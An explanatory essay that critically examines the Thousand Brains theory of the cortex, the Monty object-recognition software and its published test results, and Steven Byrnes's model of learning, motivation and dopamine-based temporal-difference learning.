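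With a whole hand, this takes fewer movements. The thumb's column may have narrowed the object down to a cup or a bowl, and the index finger's column to a cup or a glass. Long-range connections between the layer 3 cells of different columns reinforce the candidates they share, so both columns settle on the cup. Numenta calls this voting, although no central component tallies the votes. Columns for touch and vision can also vote with each other, because the connections carry only information about what the object is, not what each column is sensing.

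In simulations by Hawkins and colleagues, small networks with a single column learned to recognise hundreds of objects with tens of features each, and networks with several columns needed fewer touches to recognise an object. But the researchers fed the location into the network as an input, because they had no complete explanation of how a column would work it out. The simulations therefore show what a column could do with this information, but not that real columns have it.

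### Borrowing the brain's map

Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, found a candidate mechanism in the grid cells of the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. These cells help an animal keep track of where it is. Each one fires whenever the animal is at any of many regularly spaced points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells can track the animal's position even in the dark because they update from a copy of its movement commands, a process called path integration.

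A single grid cell can't identify a location, because it fires in many places. But grid cells are grouped into modules, and each module's lattice has its own spacing or angle. If one module can distinguish 20 positions before its pattern repeats, ten modules together can distinguish 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion. When the animal enters another familiar room, the modules line up differently, which gives each room its own set of location codes.

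Hawkins and colleagues propose that every column has cells like these in layer 6. The cells would track the location of a fingertip or a patch of the retina relative to an object, much as grid cells track a rat's location in a room. The researchers' main reason is that grid cells are complicated, so evolution seems more likely to have reused them than to have produced a second system that does the same thing. This is a sensible reason to look for grid cells throughout the cortex, but weak evidence that they are there.

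### Whole objects at every level

In the Thousand Brains theory, columns at every level of the cortical hierarchy learn whole objects, and the brain has hundreds or thousands of models of a cup. In the standard picture of vision, which *Brain-AI convergence* restates, the primary visual cortex detects local edges, higher areas extract abstract features such as faces, and only areas near the top of the hierarchy represent whole objects. Many image-recognition networks have a similar structure to the standard picture.

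The cortex's wiring gives Hawkins some support. Signals from the eye pass through the thalamus to several visual areas, not only to the lowest one, and about 40% of all the possible connections between cortical areas exist, far more than a pure hierarchy would need. Direct links even connect the primary areas for sight, hearing and touch. These links would be puzzling if the primary areas handled only simple features, because seeing a vertical edge doesn't predict any particular feeling in the fingertips. If the areas for sight and touch can both represent a cup, the links could carry votes between them. The levels would still differ in scale. Hawkins and colleagues expect the primary visual cortex to recognise the smallest legible print by itself, while large letters may be too big for it and need a higher area.

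An obvious objection is that neuroscientists have recorded from the primary visual cortex for decades and mostly found cells that respond to edges. Hawkins and colleagues reply that each object corresponds to a pattern across many cells, and each cell takes part in many patterns, so a cell recorded alone would look like an edge detector. The reply is reasonable, but it means most existing recordings can't be used to test the theory.

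The 2019 theory barely explained what the connections up and down the hierarchy are for. In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) propose that these connections let the brain represent objects as made up of other objects. They also prefer to call the cortex a heterarchy, because its areas work in parallel as well as in sequence.

The theory's proponents give the example of a mug with a logo on it. A person who already knows the logo doesn't have to learn it again to learn the mug. In 2019 they proposed that a new type of neuron, the displacement cell, would store the logo's position relative to the mug as a single vector. But a single vector can't describe a logo that bends in the middle or grows larger towards one end, and people still learn mugs with such logos in a few glances.

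The newer answer is that the cortex learns the arrangement one location at a time. A lower column representing the logo and a higher column representing the mug attend to the same spot on the mug. The lower column sends up the identity of the logo, which the higher column stores as a feature at that spot. The higher column sends down the spot's location on the mug, which the lower column links to the matching location on the logo. When the eye later returns to the spot, the higher column can prime the lower one for the logo and for the right part of it. If the logo is bent, different pairs of locations become linked. The levels can also change roles, representing a dog and its head at one moment and a head and its eye the next, so two levels are enough to learn objects nested many layers deep.

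The 2025 paper also proposes a role for the thalamus. If you tilt your head by 20 degrees while reading, the image on your retina turns, but the text doesn't seem to. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that cells in the thalamus undo the rotation before the signal reaches the cortex. Each of these cells would receive inputs from several points on the retina and pass on one of them, depending on feedback from layer 6. They say they deduced the need for several inputs before finding that other researchers had recently reported such connections. This supports the theory, but less than a prediction made before anyone had looked would, because the anatomical literature is so large that a search will often turn up something that fits. They don't yet have a detailed account of how the thalamus would work out the angle between a logo and a mug, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested their ideas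 about composition in a computer model.

### What the recordings show

The best anatomical evidence for the theory concerns movement. As far as anyone knows, every column has cells in layer 5 that send signals to motor centres below the cortex. Those in the visual cortex project to the superior colliculus, which moves the eyes. Movement signals also reach layer 6 of the primary visual cortex in mice. Hawkins is therefore right that dividing the cortex into sensory areas and motor areas is too simple. But a column could use movement signals to tell whether the eye or the world has moved, for example, without having any model of an object such as a cup.

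The evidence for grid cells outside the entorhinal cortex is suggestive and mostly indirect. Brain scans have found grid-like signals in the frontal and parietal cortex of people doing various tasks. Electrodes in human patients have picked up similar activity in frontal cortex, and Xiaoyang Long and Sheng-Jia Zhang reported grid cells in the touch area of the rat cortex. But the rat cells tracked the animal's position in its enclosure, whereas the theory requires cells that track the position of a whisker or paw on an object. In *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* (2022), Chen, Long, Zhang and colleagues think grid responses may be universal, but they call their own account speculative and write that the functions of these signals beyond the hippocampal region "remain elusive". Moser, Moser and Roudi had noted in *Network mechanisms of grid cells*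 (2014) that firing patterns as clear as those of grid cells are rare in the association cortices.

The closest match so far comes from a 2025 preprint by Linda Yu and colleagues, who found a grid-like signal in people's parietal cortex for the positions of coloured circles within a larger object. Hawkins and colleagues call this promising, but the finding doesn't show which layer the signal came from or whether other areas produce it too. They say there is "no conclusive evidence" that all columns have reference frames attached to objects, or that grid cells in layer 6 provide them.

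Hawkins and colleagues give several reasons for the gap in evidence for grid cells in the cortex. An experimenter would have to record from many cells deep in the cortex while an awake animal explored a familiar object. Identifying a grid cell usually takes minutes of recording, and an animal rarely handles one object for that long. Cells that map three-dimensional space may also not fire in a regular grid pattern. Newer recording methods should ease some of these difficulties. But Hawkins and colleagues also say that the theory's main claims would hold even if the cortex had no grid cells, so a failure to find them would be only weak evidence against the theory.

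Some of their other predictions are easier to refute. One is that when a person attends to part of a larger object, two neighbouring levels of the visual cortex represent the part and the whole at the same time. Another concerns certain cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to an edge only when it belongs to an object on a particular side. If a familiar object rotates, such a cell should keep responding to the same edge, even though the edge's angle on the retina has changed.

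Neuroscientists also dispute whether columns have a particular function. Hawkins and colleagues conceded in 2017 that giving them any function "remains controversial", and cited a critical review by the neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams. In 2019 they described "column" as a convenient name for a patch of cortex of about a square millimetre, with no physical border. This definition avoids the problem that anatomists often can't find the edges of columns, but it doesn't explain why a patch of that size, rather than a whole area or several areas together, should be the unit that learns a complete object.

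The argument from prediction has the same problem. People can predict what a finger will feel after a new movement, so something in the brain must keep track of the finger's location. Five fingers can touch five different places at once, so it is reasonable to expect several such trackers. But this falls far short of showing that every column has a tracker and a set of object models.

### From cups to concepts

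Hawkins applies the theory to thought in general. In the 2019 paper, a column's input can be a word or an equation that another part of the cortex has already recognised, and a "movement" can be a verb or a mathematical operation, so thinking is movement through a space of ideas. Someone stuck on an equation may be using the wrong operation, much as a column that received images from the eye but movement signals from a finger could never learn the shape of a cup. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) stress in *Thousand-Brains Systems* that the theory covers all objects, including abstract concepts of society and mathematics.

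The case for this rests partly on cortical uniformity, which is still unsettled, but brain scans provide more direct support. In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues taught volunteers about cartoon birds whose necks and legs varied in length, and found a grid-like signal as the volunteers imagined one bird changing into another. In 2021 Seongmin Park and colleagues reported a similar signal when people compared strangers who differed in competence and popularity. These results suggest that the brain can use map-like codes for things that aren't places. But the experimenters chose material that varied along two smooth scales, so it already had the form of a map. Grammar and algebra don't have ready-made scales like these. Hawkins and colleagues say that a column has to discover the right dimensions itself, but they don't explain how.

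This is the least tested part of the theory and the part that matters most for AGI. Modeling cups and staplers by touch would be useful to a robot, but running a company also requires understanding contracts, prices and other people's intentions. The published tests of Monty, the first program built on the theory, involve household objects.

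## What has the Thousand Brains software, Monty, been shown to do?

Monty can recognise a household object and determine its orientation from a series of small close-ups. In its best published test, it identified the correct object out of 77 in 98.6% of trials. It can learn an object from a few views, and learning new objects barely affects its recognition of old ones. But the objects in these tests were simulated, stationary and shown one at a time. During training, the researchers also supplied each object's name and orientation.

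Monty is named after Vernon Mountcastle. Anyone can download and reuse its code. Most of the evidence for what it can do comes from the first published measurements, by Leadholm and colleagues, who work at the Thousand Brains Project.

### The parts

A sensor module converts raw input into a standard message. In the experiments the input was a patch of 64 × 64 pixels from a simulated camera that records distance as well as colour. The module describes only the point at the centre of the patch:

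message = (x, S, n)

Here x is the point's location in space. S is the surface's orientation, which the module works out from the direction the surface faces and the directions in which it curves most and least. The remaining features, n, include colour and how sharply the surface curves.

A learning module, the counterpart of a cortical column, stores models of objects and compares incoming messages with them. It can also send out a goal, which is a position and angle for the sensor. The motor system turns goals into movements. These parts all use the same message format, the Cortical Messaging Protocol, so a learning module can process messages from a camera or a touch sensor in the same way. In principle this would let modules for sight and touch vote together, but Leadholm and colleagues left that for later work.

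Monty contains no simulated neurons or grid cells. It represents a location on an object as three ordinary coordinates, so it works without an answer to the unsettled question of how a cortical column would represent one. Its success can therefore show only that the method is useful for engineering, not that the cortex works this way.

### Storing and matching points

To learn an object, Monty moves its sensor over the surface and builds up a list of points. After each movement, the learning module calculates how far the sensor has moved and updates its location on the object:

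v = x(now) − x(before)

p(now) = p(before) + R⁻¹v

The rotation R describes how the object is turned, and R⁻¹ converts the movement into the object's own coordinates. The module then stores the surface orientation and other features at location p, unless it already has a very similar point nearby. It needs only one visit to store a point, whereas an ordinary network needs many repetitions to learn something.

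Recognition is harder because the module doesn't know the object, its rotation or where on the object the sensor has landed. It therefore keeps thousands of hypotheses, each of which combines an object, a rotation R, a location p and an evidence score e. The first message generates them. For every stored point on every known object, the module calculates the rotation that would make the stored surface line up with the sensed one:

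R = S(sensed) × S(stored)⁻¹

Because Monty calculates an object's rotation directly, it can recognise the object at an angle that was not in its training. Some surfaces fit more than one rotation. A flat patch looks the same however it turns about its centre, so a single stored point may produce several hypotheses.

With each later movement, every hypothesis still in contention gets a new location and a new score:

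p ← p + R⁻¹v

e ← e + (surface score) + (feature score)

The module looks for stored points close to the new p. The surface score is positive if the sensed orientation agrees with the stored one and negative if it doesn't. The feature score can only add evidence, so a wrong colour can't rule out an object. Leadholm and colleagues defend this choice with the example of a heart symbol, which people recognise by its shape even when it isn't red.

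Monty stops when the best hypothesis leads every other one by a set margin θ:

e(best) − θ > e(other), for every other hypothesis

If that hasn't happened after 500 steps, Monty answers with the leading hypothesis. Some objects, such as a plain bowl, would never produce a clear winner because they look the same from every side. So when the only remaining hypotheses are rotations of one object, and they stay tied for five steps, Monty reports that the object is symmetrical and stops.

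A simplified example has three hypotheses: a mug with its handle on the right, the same mug with its handle on the left, and a can. A matching surface scores +1 and a mismatch −1. The sensor first touches a curved wall at the front, which fits all three, so each has a score of 1. Then it moves round to the right. In the first hypothesis, this movement leads to the handle. In the second, the mug is turned halfway round, so the same movement leads to the wall opposite the handle. The can also has wall there. The sensor finds a handle, and the scores become 2, 0 and 0. With a margin of 1, Monty stops and reports a mug with its handle on the right. If somebody had painted the mug green since training, the first hypothesis would get no colour bonus but would lose no points.

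Monty works out where its sensor is on an object using methods similar to those robots have used for years to work out where they are in a building. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge this and compare Monty's list of hypotheses to a particle filter, a standard tool that tracks many possible positions and favours those that fit the latest readings.

### Where to look next

The experiments used two kinds of simulated sensor. One pivots in place, like an eye, and during recognition it scans the visible side of the object at random. The other moves along the surface, like a finger, and has a built-in rule for following rims, handles and other strongly curved parts. The rule doesn't depend on identifying the object.

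A learning module can also use its models to choose where to look next. It lines up the models for its two leading hypotheses in space and picks the point on the leading model that is farthest from anything on the other. If the leading model is a mug and the other is a can, this point is on the handle. With the finger-like sensor, this method raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and reduced the median number of steps from 30 to 28. The improvement is small because following the curves already worked well. The task is easier in the simulator than it would be for a robot, because the sensor jumps straight to the chosen point and no arm has to reach around the object.

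Learning modules can share their hypotheses by voting. If one finger might be touching the rim of a mug and a second finger is eight centimetres away, the first finger's module can calculate where on the mug the second finger should be. Its vote then supports only hypotheses that place the second finger near that spot. Two modules that have both detected mug-like surfaces therefore reinforce each other only if their positions are consistent.

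Leadholm and colleagues found that Monty needed far fewer steps when they added modules, while its accuracy stayed roughly the same. Voting may not account for all of that gain, because in this experiment Monty stopped as soon as any two modules had reached an answer. The fastest two of many modules will tend to finish sooner than the only two available, even if none of them communicate. Repeating the test with voting switched off would show how much the votes contribute.

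### Seventy-seven household objects

The main tests used the YCB set, a standard collection of objects for robotics research that includes cups, cutlery, tools and packaged food. Monty learned a simulated copy of each object from 14 angles, which correspond to the six faces and eight corners of a cube. Leadholm and colleagues then made the tests progressively harder.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
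|---|---|---|
| Angles from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Angles from training, with sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New random angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New angles and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New angles, noise, and every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Even in the easiest condition, the sensor took a different path from the one in training, so Monty couldn't succeed by replaying a sequence. The noise included random errors in every sensed location, with a standard deviation of two millimetres. Monty's training included no noise, new angles or changed colours.

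The result for new angles is impressive. It covers 1,078 trials, with 14 random angles per object, and follows from the way Monty calculates rotations. The blue test shows that Monty relies mostly on shape, since it would get only 1.3% right by guessing. Changing the colour lowered accuracy by another 15 percentage points. Some of the objects have almost the same shape, and people would struggle to tell them apart without colour too. The scoring rule may add to the problem, because a misleading blue can't count against the right object but can add evidence for an object that really is blue.

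A separate analysis supports the emphasis on shape. Leadholm and colleagues checked which of ten objects gained evidence together while Monty explored them. The objects fell into groups of cutlery, boxes and cups. Cups without handles were closer to one another than to the mug, and a yellow cup was far from a mostly yellow box of sugar.

The rotation errors cover only trials in which Monty identified the right object. When it reports that an object is symmetrical, the error is the distance to the closest of the tied rotations. This is fair if the object really does look the same at all of those rotations, but it would understate the errors if Monty reported symmetry too readily. To check, the researchers turned the stored models to the tied rotations and measured the distance between their points. The models were nearly indistinguishable.

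The simulation also left out much of what makes vision difficult. Nothing hid the object or stood next to it, so Monty didn't have to separate it from other objects. The camera supplied depth directly. A separate wide-angle view helped place the sensor on the object at the start and bring it back if it slipped off, although the learning modules never received that image. Real depth cameras also have trouble with glass and shiny metal, and small random errors in location don't reproduce that problem.

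The tests were also limited to objects Monty had already learned. Monty had to recognise a particular mug from a new angle, but never a mug of a different design. Recognising a new mug as a mug is much closer to what people usually mean by knowing what a mug is.

### Learning from few views

Monty learns quickly compared with deep networks. After one view of each object, it correctly identified about half of the test views. After eight views of each, or around 600 training examples, it reached 88%. One view can be enough to recognize an object from other angles because many objects have sides that look alike.

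Leadholm and colleagues compared this with vision transformers, deep networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. A transformer that started with random weights scored about 30% after one view of each object, even though it went through the training pictures 75 times. When it went through them only once, it never did much better than chance. Another transformer, first trained on 14 million photographs, roughly matched Monty at naming the household objects but was much worse at judging their rotation. With fewer than 32 views per object, the researchers often couldn't find any training settings that improved its rotation error.

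Monty estimated rotation less reliably with so little training. When it had learned from eight views, its mean error was 46 degrees. In the earlier tests, Monty had learned from 14 views, and the errors of a few degrees were medians, which are little affected by occasional large errors.

The comparison restricted Monty to using the eye-like sensor from a fixed position, without choosing informative points to look at, because the transformers couldn't look round the back of an object either. But it favoured Monty in other ways. Each of Monty's "views" was a scan made up of many close-ups, whereas a transformer received one picture of 224 × 224 pixels. The transformers also had no data augmentation, the standard practice of training on altered copies of each picture. The researchers left it out so that both systems would have the same data. That is reasonable for comparing learning methods,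 but it means the transformers' scores don't show the best an engineer could get from them.

Most importantly, Monty's programmers built in three-dimensional geometry by writing the calculations that find the direction of a surface, track a movement and rotate a model. A transformer that starts with random weights has to learn all of this from pictures. The results show that built-in geometry greatly reduces the data needed for geometric tasks, and Leadholm and colleagues likewise credit reference frames for the fast learning. The results don't show that Monty would have a similar advantage in a subject whose structure nobody has programmed.

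It would be more revealing to compare Monty with an ordinary robotics program that matches depth readings to stored 3D models, because such a program would have the same built-in geometry without being based on a theory of the cortex. Leadholm and colleagues discuss an earlier system, by Browatzki and others, that recognised objects by moving and tracking hypotheses, but their experiments compare Monty only with transformers. So it remains unclear how much of Monty's performance depends on anything specific to the Thousand Brains theory.

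### Learning one object at a time

The same paper tested continual learning by teaching the 77 objects one at a time. After each new object, the researchers tested Monty on everything it had learned so far. Its accuracy fell only slightly over the whole sequence, as similar objects began to interfere with one another. The transformer showed catastrophic forgetting, even though it had already been trained on photographs.

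Monty avoids this by starting a new model for each new object and leaving the others unchanged. The transformer doesn't keep objects separate, so if all its current training pictures show a mug, it can eliminate its error by answering "mug" to everything. The researchers tried to limit the forgetting by stopping each round of training once the transformer reached 90% accuracy on the new object. They didn't use the usual remedy, replay, which mixes old examples into the training.

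Replay would have changed the test, because the point was to learn without revisiting old material. But even under that rule, an engineer could, for example, freeze the trained network, save its output for a few pictures of each new object, and identify later pictures by finding the closest saved output. This method also avoids overwriting, for much the same reason as Monty does. The experiment shows that Monty can add objects without overwriting what it has learned and that a transformer trained in the ordinary way can't, but it doesn't show that reference frames are necessary for this.

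Monty also relied on the labels to determine whether an object was new and, if it wasn't, which model to extend. Doing this without labels is a difficult part of continual learning. An animal has to decide whether it is looking at a new cup or a familiar one in poor light, and mistaking a new cup for a familiar one would add the new cup's features to the wrong model.

### The cost of computation

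According to Leadholm and colleagues, Monty learned the full set with about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations than the transformer that had trained on photographs. The paper also compares Monty with the transformer that started from random weights, but it prints that ratio as "34,0000", and the web version of February 2026 still has the misprint. The intended figure must be about 34,000, because the paper estimates training cost from the number of images and the number of passes through them:

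Photographs: 14,000,000 images × 90 passes = 1,260,000,000

Household objects: 77 × 14 images × 75 passes = 80,850

The first total is about 15,600 times the second, and 528 million divided by 15,600 is roughly 34,000.

The larger ratio counts all the training on photographs toward a task with 77 objects. Developers normally do that training once and reuse the network for many purposes. Without the photographs, the remaining training consisted of 25 passes through the household pictures, which by the same arithmetic took about 11,000 times as many operations as Monty's learning. Neither ratio translates directly into time or electricity, because graphics processors are very good at the large matrix multiplications in a transformer and less suited to searching lists of points.

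On these 77 objects, Monty was more accurate than the transformers for a given amount of computation, especially when it could move around them. But every object Monty knows adds hypotheses to check, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of objects. A transformer does almost the same amount of work per picture for several thousand objects as for 77, so the comparison becomes less favourable to Monty as the number of objects grows.

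Monty's memory also grows as it learns more objects. After learning all 77, it held about 4 million stored numbers, compared with about 86 million weights in the transformer. Leadholm and colleagues use this comparison to argue that extra storage doesn't explain Monty's resistance to forgetting, and they cite earlier work in which a similar model with a fixed memory also resisted forgetting. But Monty stored about 52,000 numbers per object. At that rate, it would need over a billion to learn 21,000 objects, the number of categories in the transformer's training photographs.

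A forum member asked about this increase when the Thousand Brains Project announced the paper in its *Major Milestone Alert*. The team replied that Monty currently expands its memory without limit, but later versions could merge similar models or build objects from shared parts. Each module might eventually have a fixed capacity and perform gradually worse as it filled up. A team member guessed that a single module, like a single column, should store models of between 10 and 100 objects. The module in the main tests is already near the top of that range, so a system with broad knowledge would need many modules that store models of different objects.

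The same announcement says Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers", but the paper states that its main purpose isn't to show that Monty is better than every other learning system. The paper's more careful description is better, given how narrow the task is.

### Progress in 2026

Leadholm and colleagues say that Monty is at an early stage of development and that their tests left out moving objects, objects made of other objects, learning without labels, and actions that change the world. In the Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (December 2025), Hawkins said the project's aims for 2026 were to expand the community, build a platform that other people can use, and add capabilities.

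The Thousand Brains Project's most visible work has been on compositional objects, which are objects made of other objects. This work was already under way in 2025, according to the project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025), a talk on the program's history. The following month, in the project's *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026), the team debated whether to write a paper on the subject or continue development. They expected compositional models to help Monty learn faster and cope better with new combinations, and discussed figures that might illustrate this. The project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) then reported improvements in compositional modeling between January and March. Its written summary gives no accuracy numbers, so outsiders can't yet compare the new version with the results on single objects.

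Monty's documentation describes the existing software as suited to objects that don't change. Handling moving objects would require a change to the design, because a list of features at fixed locations can describe a closed stapler but not how it opens. The Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors*, part of that documentation, proposes a second reference frame for behaviour, in enough detail to program. Monty would also have to recognise a familiar behaviour on an unfamiliar object, so that a person wouldn't need to teach it how each hinged lid opens.

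Monty's basic design includes learning without labels. The program would first try to recognise what it was sensing, then extend the matching model or, if none matched, start a new one. Leadholm and colleagues describe this procedure but don't test it. Testing it would matter more than gaining another point or two of accuracy with labels, because the project presents Monty as a system that learns from its own experience.

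Much of the other work in early 2026 was engineering. The Thousand Brains Project merged 197 sets of changes into the code, built a prototype connecting Monty to the physics simulator MuJoCo, and finished a research prototype of a sensor module for two-dimensional input. The simulator should eventually allow experiments in which Monty pushes or picks up objects, abilities it would need for any task beyond perception. The project has also run a robot hackathon and explored medical ultrasound, but all the accuracy figures in the paper come from simulation.

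Monty is also far smaller than the brain it is modeled on. The Thousand Brains Project's *A Thousand Brains on a Thousand Chips* (2026) examines what it would take to run 200,000 learning modules, its figure for the scale of the human neocortex. It compares ordinary processors, graphics processors, and chips that calculate inside their memory. The third kind is a natural candidate because each module mostly uses its own stored models. Even with a fast enough computer, researchers would have to work out what 200,000 modules should learn and whether their votes would still lead to sensible answers.

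### Language, planning and the rest

None of Monty's published results involve language, mathematics or reasoning about other people. Its planning consists of choosing where to put a sensor next in order to identify an object. It has no tasks that take many steps towards a distant goal. It also doesn't learn from reward, though Leadholm and colleagues say this could be added later. At the end of the December presentation, in the Thousand Brains Project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), viewers asked how soon Monty could learn language, how the team would extend it to abstract thought and planning, and whether it could generalise or be creative without a hippocampus or reward signals.

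In the Thousand Brains Project forum thread *How Does the Hierarchical Reasoning Model Fit into the TBP?*, Hawkins argues that intelligence depends on how a system works internally, so a list of abilities is the wrong way to judge it. He compares a toaster and a laptop, which both contain computers although the laptop can do much more. On this view, Monty could already be a simple intelligent machine, because it learns models of things by moving its sensors.

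The comparison works for computers because mathematicians have proved that any universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. Nobody has proved anything equivalent for learning modules. A module that can learn 77 objects might be able to learn grammar or company law if it received the right inputs, or it might need machinery that Monty doesn't have. Whether a system is AGI depends on what it can do, and Monty's published tests have measured only how well it recognises objects and judges their orientation.

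## How does Steven Byrnes's model explain learning and motivation?

Byrnes's model tries to explain how animals set their own goals, unlike Monty, whose goals are set by whoever runs it. It also tries to explain how a person who starts with a few crude needs can come to want a promotion or a fair trial. In the model, the cortex comes up with thoughts, innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem keep or reject them, and learned predictors connect the cortex to those circuits.

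### Two subsystems

Byrnes calls more than 90% of the human brain the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, cerebellum and amygdala (best known for its role in fear), all of which he thinks learn from scratch. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which genes wire for particular jobs. In *Two subsystems* he compares its contents to the detailed rules in tax software, such as which extra form a Californian company has to attach. One rule in the brain produces goosebumps in the cold. When the body runs short of food, another causes hunger, makes finding food rewarding, and reduces fertility and sensitivity to pain.

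Some of these rules work without the cortex. In the comments on *The short-term predictor* (revised 2026), Byrnes cites a 1982 experiment in which infant rats suckled normally after researchers removed their cortex. He calls this only suggestive, since the rats still had other parts of the Learning Subsystem.

The Steering Subsystem also trains the learning parts, which is how it got its name. The same program can master chess or Go, depending on what earns it a reward. Byrnes suggests that squirrels and people likewise have roughly similar learning algorithms, but that their brainstems reward different things, such as burying nuts for squirrels and gaining status for people.

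Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and steering parts resembles the older "lizard brain" theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 70s. That theory held that evolution added an emotional brain on top of a reptilian one, and then a thinking brain on top of both. Byrnes agrees with critics that the theory is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of all three. He thinks learning and steering parts have existed side by side for at least half a billion years, while their proportions have changed. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 45% of a crocodile's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a person's. This trend fits his view that flexible behaviour takes a lot of learning tissue, but the percentages would look the same if the added tissue were prewired.

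### Learning from hindsight

The basic component of the model is a circuit that Byrnes calls a short-term predictor. For example, a golfer who often gets hit in the face half a second after somebody shouts "Fore!" will soon flinch at the shout alone. The circuit responsible receives context signals from many parts of the brain and outputs the command to flinch. It also receives a supervisor signal, which indicates what the output should have been. The circuit strengthens connections from context signals that tend to be active about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor signal, so it can learn cues that the golfer's ancestors never encountered, such as the sight of a golf club.

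Engineers call this supervised learning. It is faster than learning from reward, because the supervisor signal contains the right answer, while a reward indicates only how well things went. Byrnes expects brains to use supervised learning wherever they can, but he thinks they have to use trial and error when nobody can supply the right answer, as when a mathematician's proof has failed.

Many useful predictions have to reach further ahead than a fraction of a second. Digestion works better, for instance, if the body starts making enzymes before a meal arrives. Byrnes's long-term predictor is a short-term predictor that supplies part of its own training signal, with an innate circuit switching it between two modes. In override mode, the innate circuit has good evidence, such as food in the mouth and too few enzymes to digest it, and it sends the correct value, R. In defer-to-predictor mode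 it has no such evidence, so it passes the predictor's output, p, through to the body and also returns it as the supervisor signal, s:

s(t) = R in override mode, or p(t) in defer-to-predictor mode

change in p = α × [s(t) − p(t − d)]

Here d is the lead time of perhaps 0.3 seconds, and α sets how fast the predictor learns. The change affects the predictor's output the next time the earlier situation occurs.

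In defer-to-predictor mode, the predictor adjusts each output towards the one that came just after it. If nothing is happening, the two are equal and the predictor learns nothing. If a waiter appears with a tray, the output rises, and the predictor learns to raise it a moment earlier next time. The overrides keep its predictions tied to real meals.

Byrnes illustrates the two modes with a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. His drama teacher had him stand on top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. After about 15 minutes of terror, it suddenly vanished for good. In Byrnes's reading, the predictors kept predicting fear and the brainstem kept deferring to them. Because nothing had happened for so long, an innate circuit eventually overrode the predictors, and the correction retrained them. One man's recollection is weak evidence, but the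 story shows why a predictor that trains on its own output can stay wrong for years.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

The long-term predictor is closely related to temporal-difference learning, a method that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s. The learner gives each situation a value, meaning the reward it expects from then on. It then corrects that value at every step, without waiting to see how things turn out in the end:

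error = reward + later value − present value

new value = present value + learning rate × error

Suppose a cue, A, leads to a short wait, B, and then to a reward of 1. The values of A and B start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and later rewards count as much as immediate ones. (Researchers usually multiply the later value by a discount factor slightly below 1.) On the first trial, A leads only to B, which has no value yet, so A stays at 0. When the reward arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so B rises to 0.5. On the second trial, moving from A to B produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so A rises to 0.25.

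| Trial | Error on moving from A to B | New value of A | Error at the reward | New value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

After many trials both values approach 1. The reward then causes no error, because the learner fully expects it. But the cue causes an error if it comes without warning, because the expected reward jumps from 0 to 1 when A appears. If the reward doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

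*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. The monkeys got a drop of juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice should have come. No signal marked that moment, so the brain must have been keeping time.

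The error rule also explains a result in animal learning called blocking. If a rat already knows that a light means food, and experimenters then add a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The rat already expects food when it sees the light, so there is no error to learn from.

In *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998), Hollerman and Schultz found the same sort of signal in two groups of midbrain neurons while monkeys were learning which pictures led to juice. According to the review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010), the response grows with the difference between the actual and expected reward, and a late reward causes a dip at the time it was expected and a burst when it arrives. Another review, *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (2020), reports that many later studies fit the 1997 finding.

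Dopamine activity doesn't match temporal-difference learning perfectly. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024), average firing across 44 neurons in rats changed in the predicted directions, but only 13 of the neurons changed significantly for unexpected rewards and 7 for missing ones. Dips are harder to detect because firing rates can't fall below zero. Other results fit less well. *Reward Contexts Extend Dopamine Signals to Unrewarded Stimuli* (2014) describes dopamine neurons that responded to pictures that brought no juice, and in most of them the response didn't vary significantly with whether a cue had predicted the picture. Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory has argued since 2022 that temporal-difference learning is the wrong explanation, and that dopamine helps an animal look back from a reward to identify its cause.

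Even if the standard explanation is right, it covers only part of what Byrnes needs. It explains how an animal learns to expect reward, but not what the brain treats as a reward.

### One thought, all the way round

In Byrnes's model, a thought is whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment. Suppose you are hungry at your desk and think of the soup in the fridge. The cortex is picturing the soup and forming an intention to stand up, so both are part of the thought. Byrnes calls the cortex in this role the Thought Generator. What you see and know limits the thoughts it can produce. For example, you can imagine a cat on your desk, but you can't make yourself see one.

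The thought then goes to the Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of long-term predictors that Byrnes places mainly in the striatum and amygdala. Each one predicts a different signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as salivation, goosebumps or the stress hormone cortisol. The most important one predicts valence, the brain's overall assessment of whether the current thought is good or bad. Past lunches have trained the assessors to predict food, saliva and positive valence when the neurons involved in thinking about soup are active.

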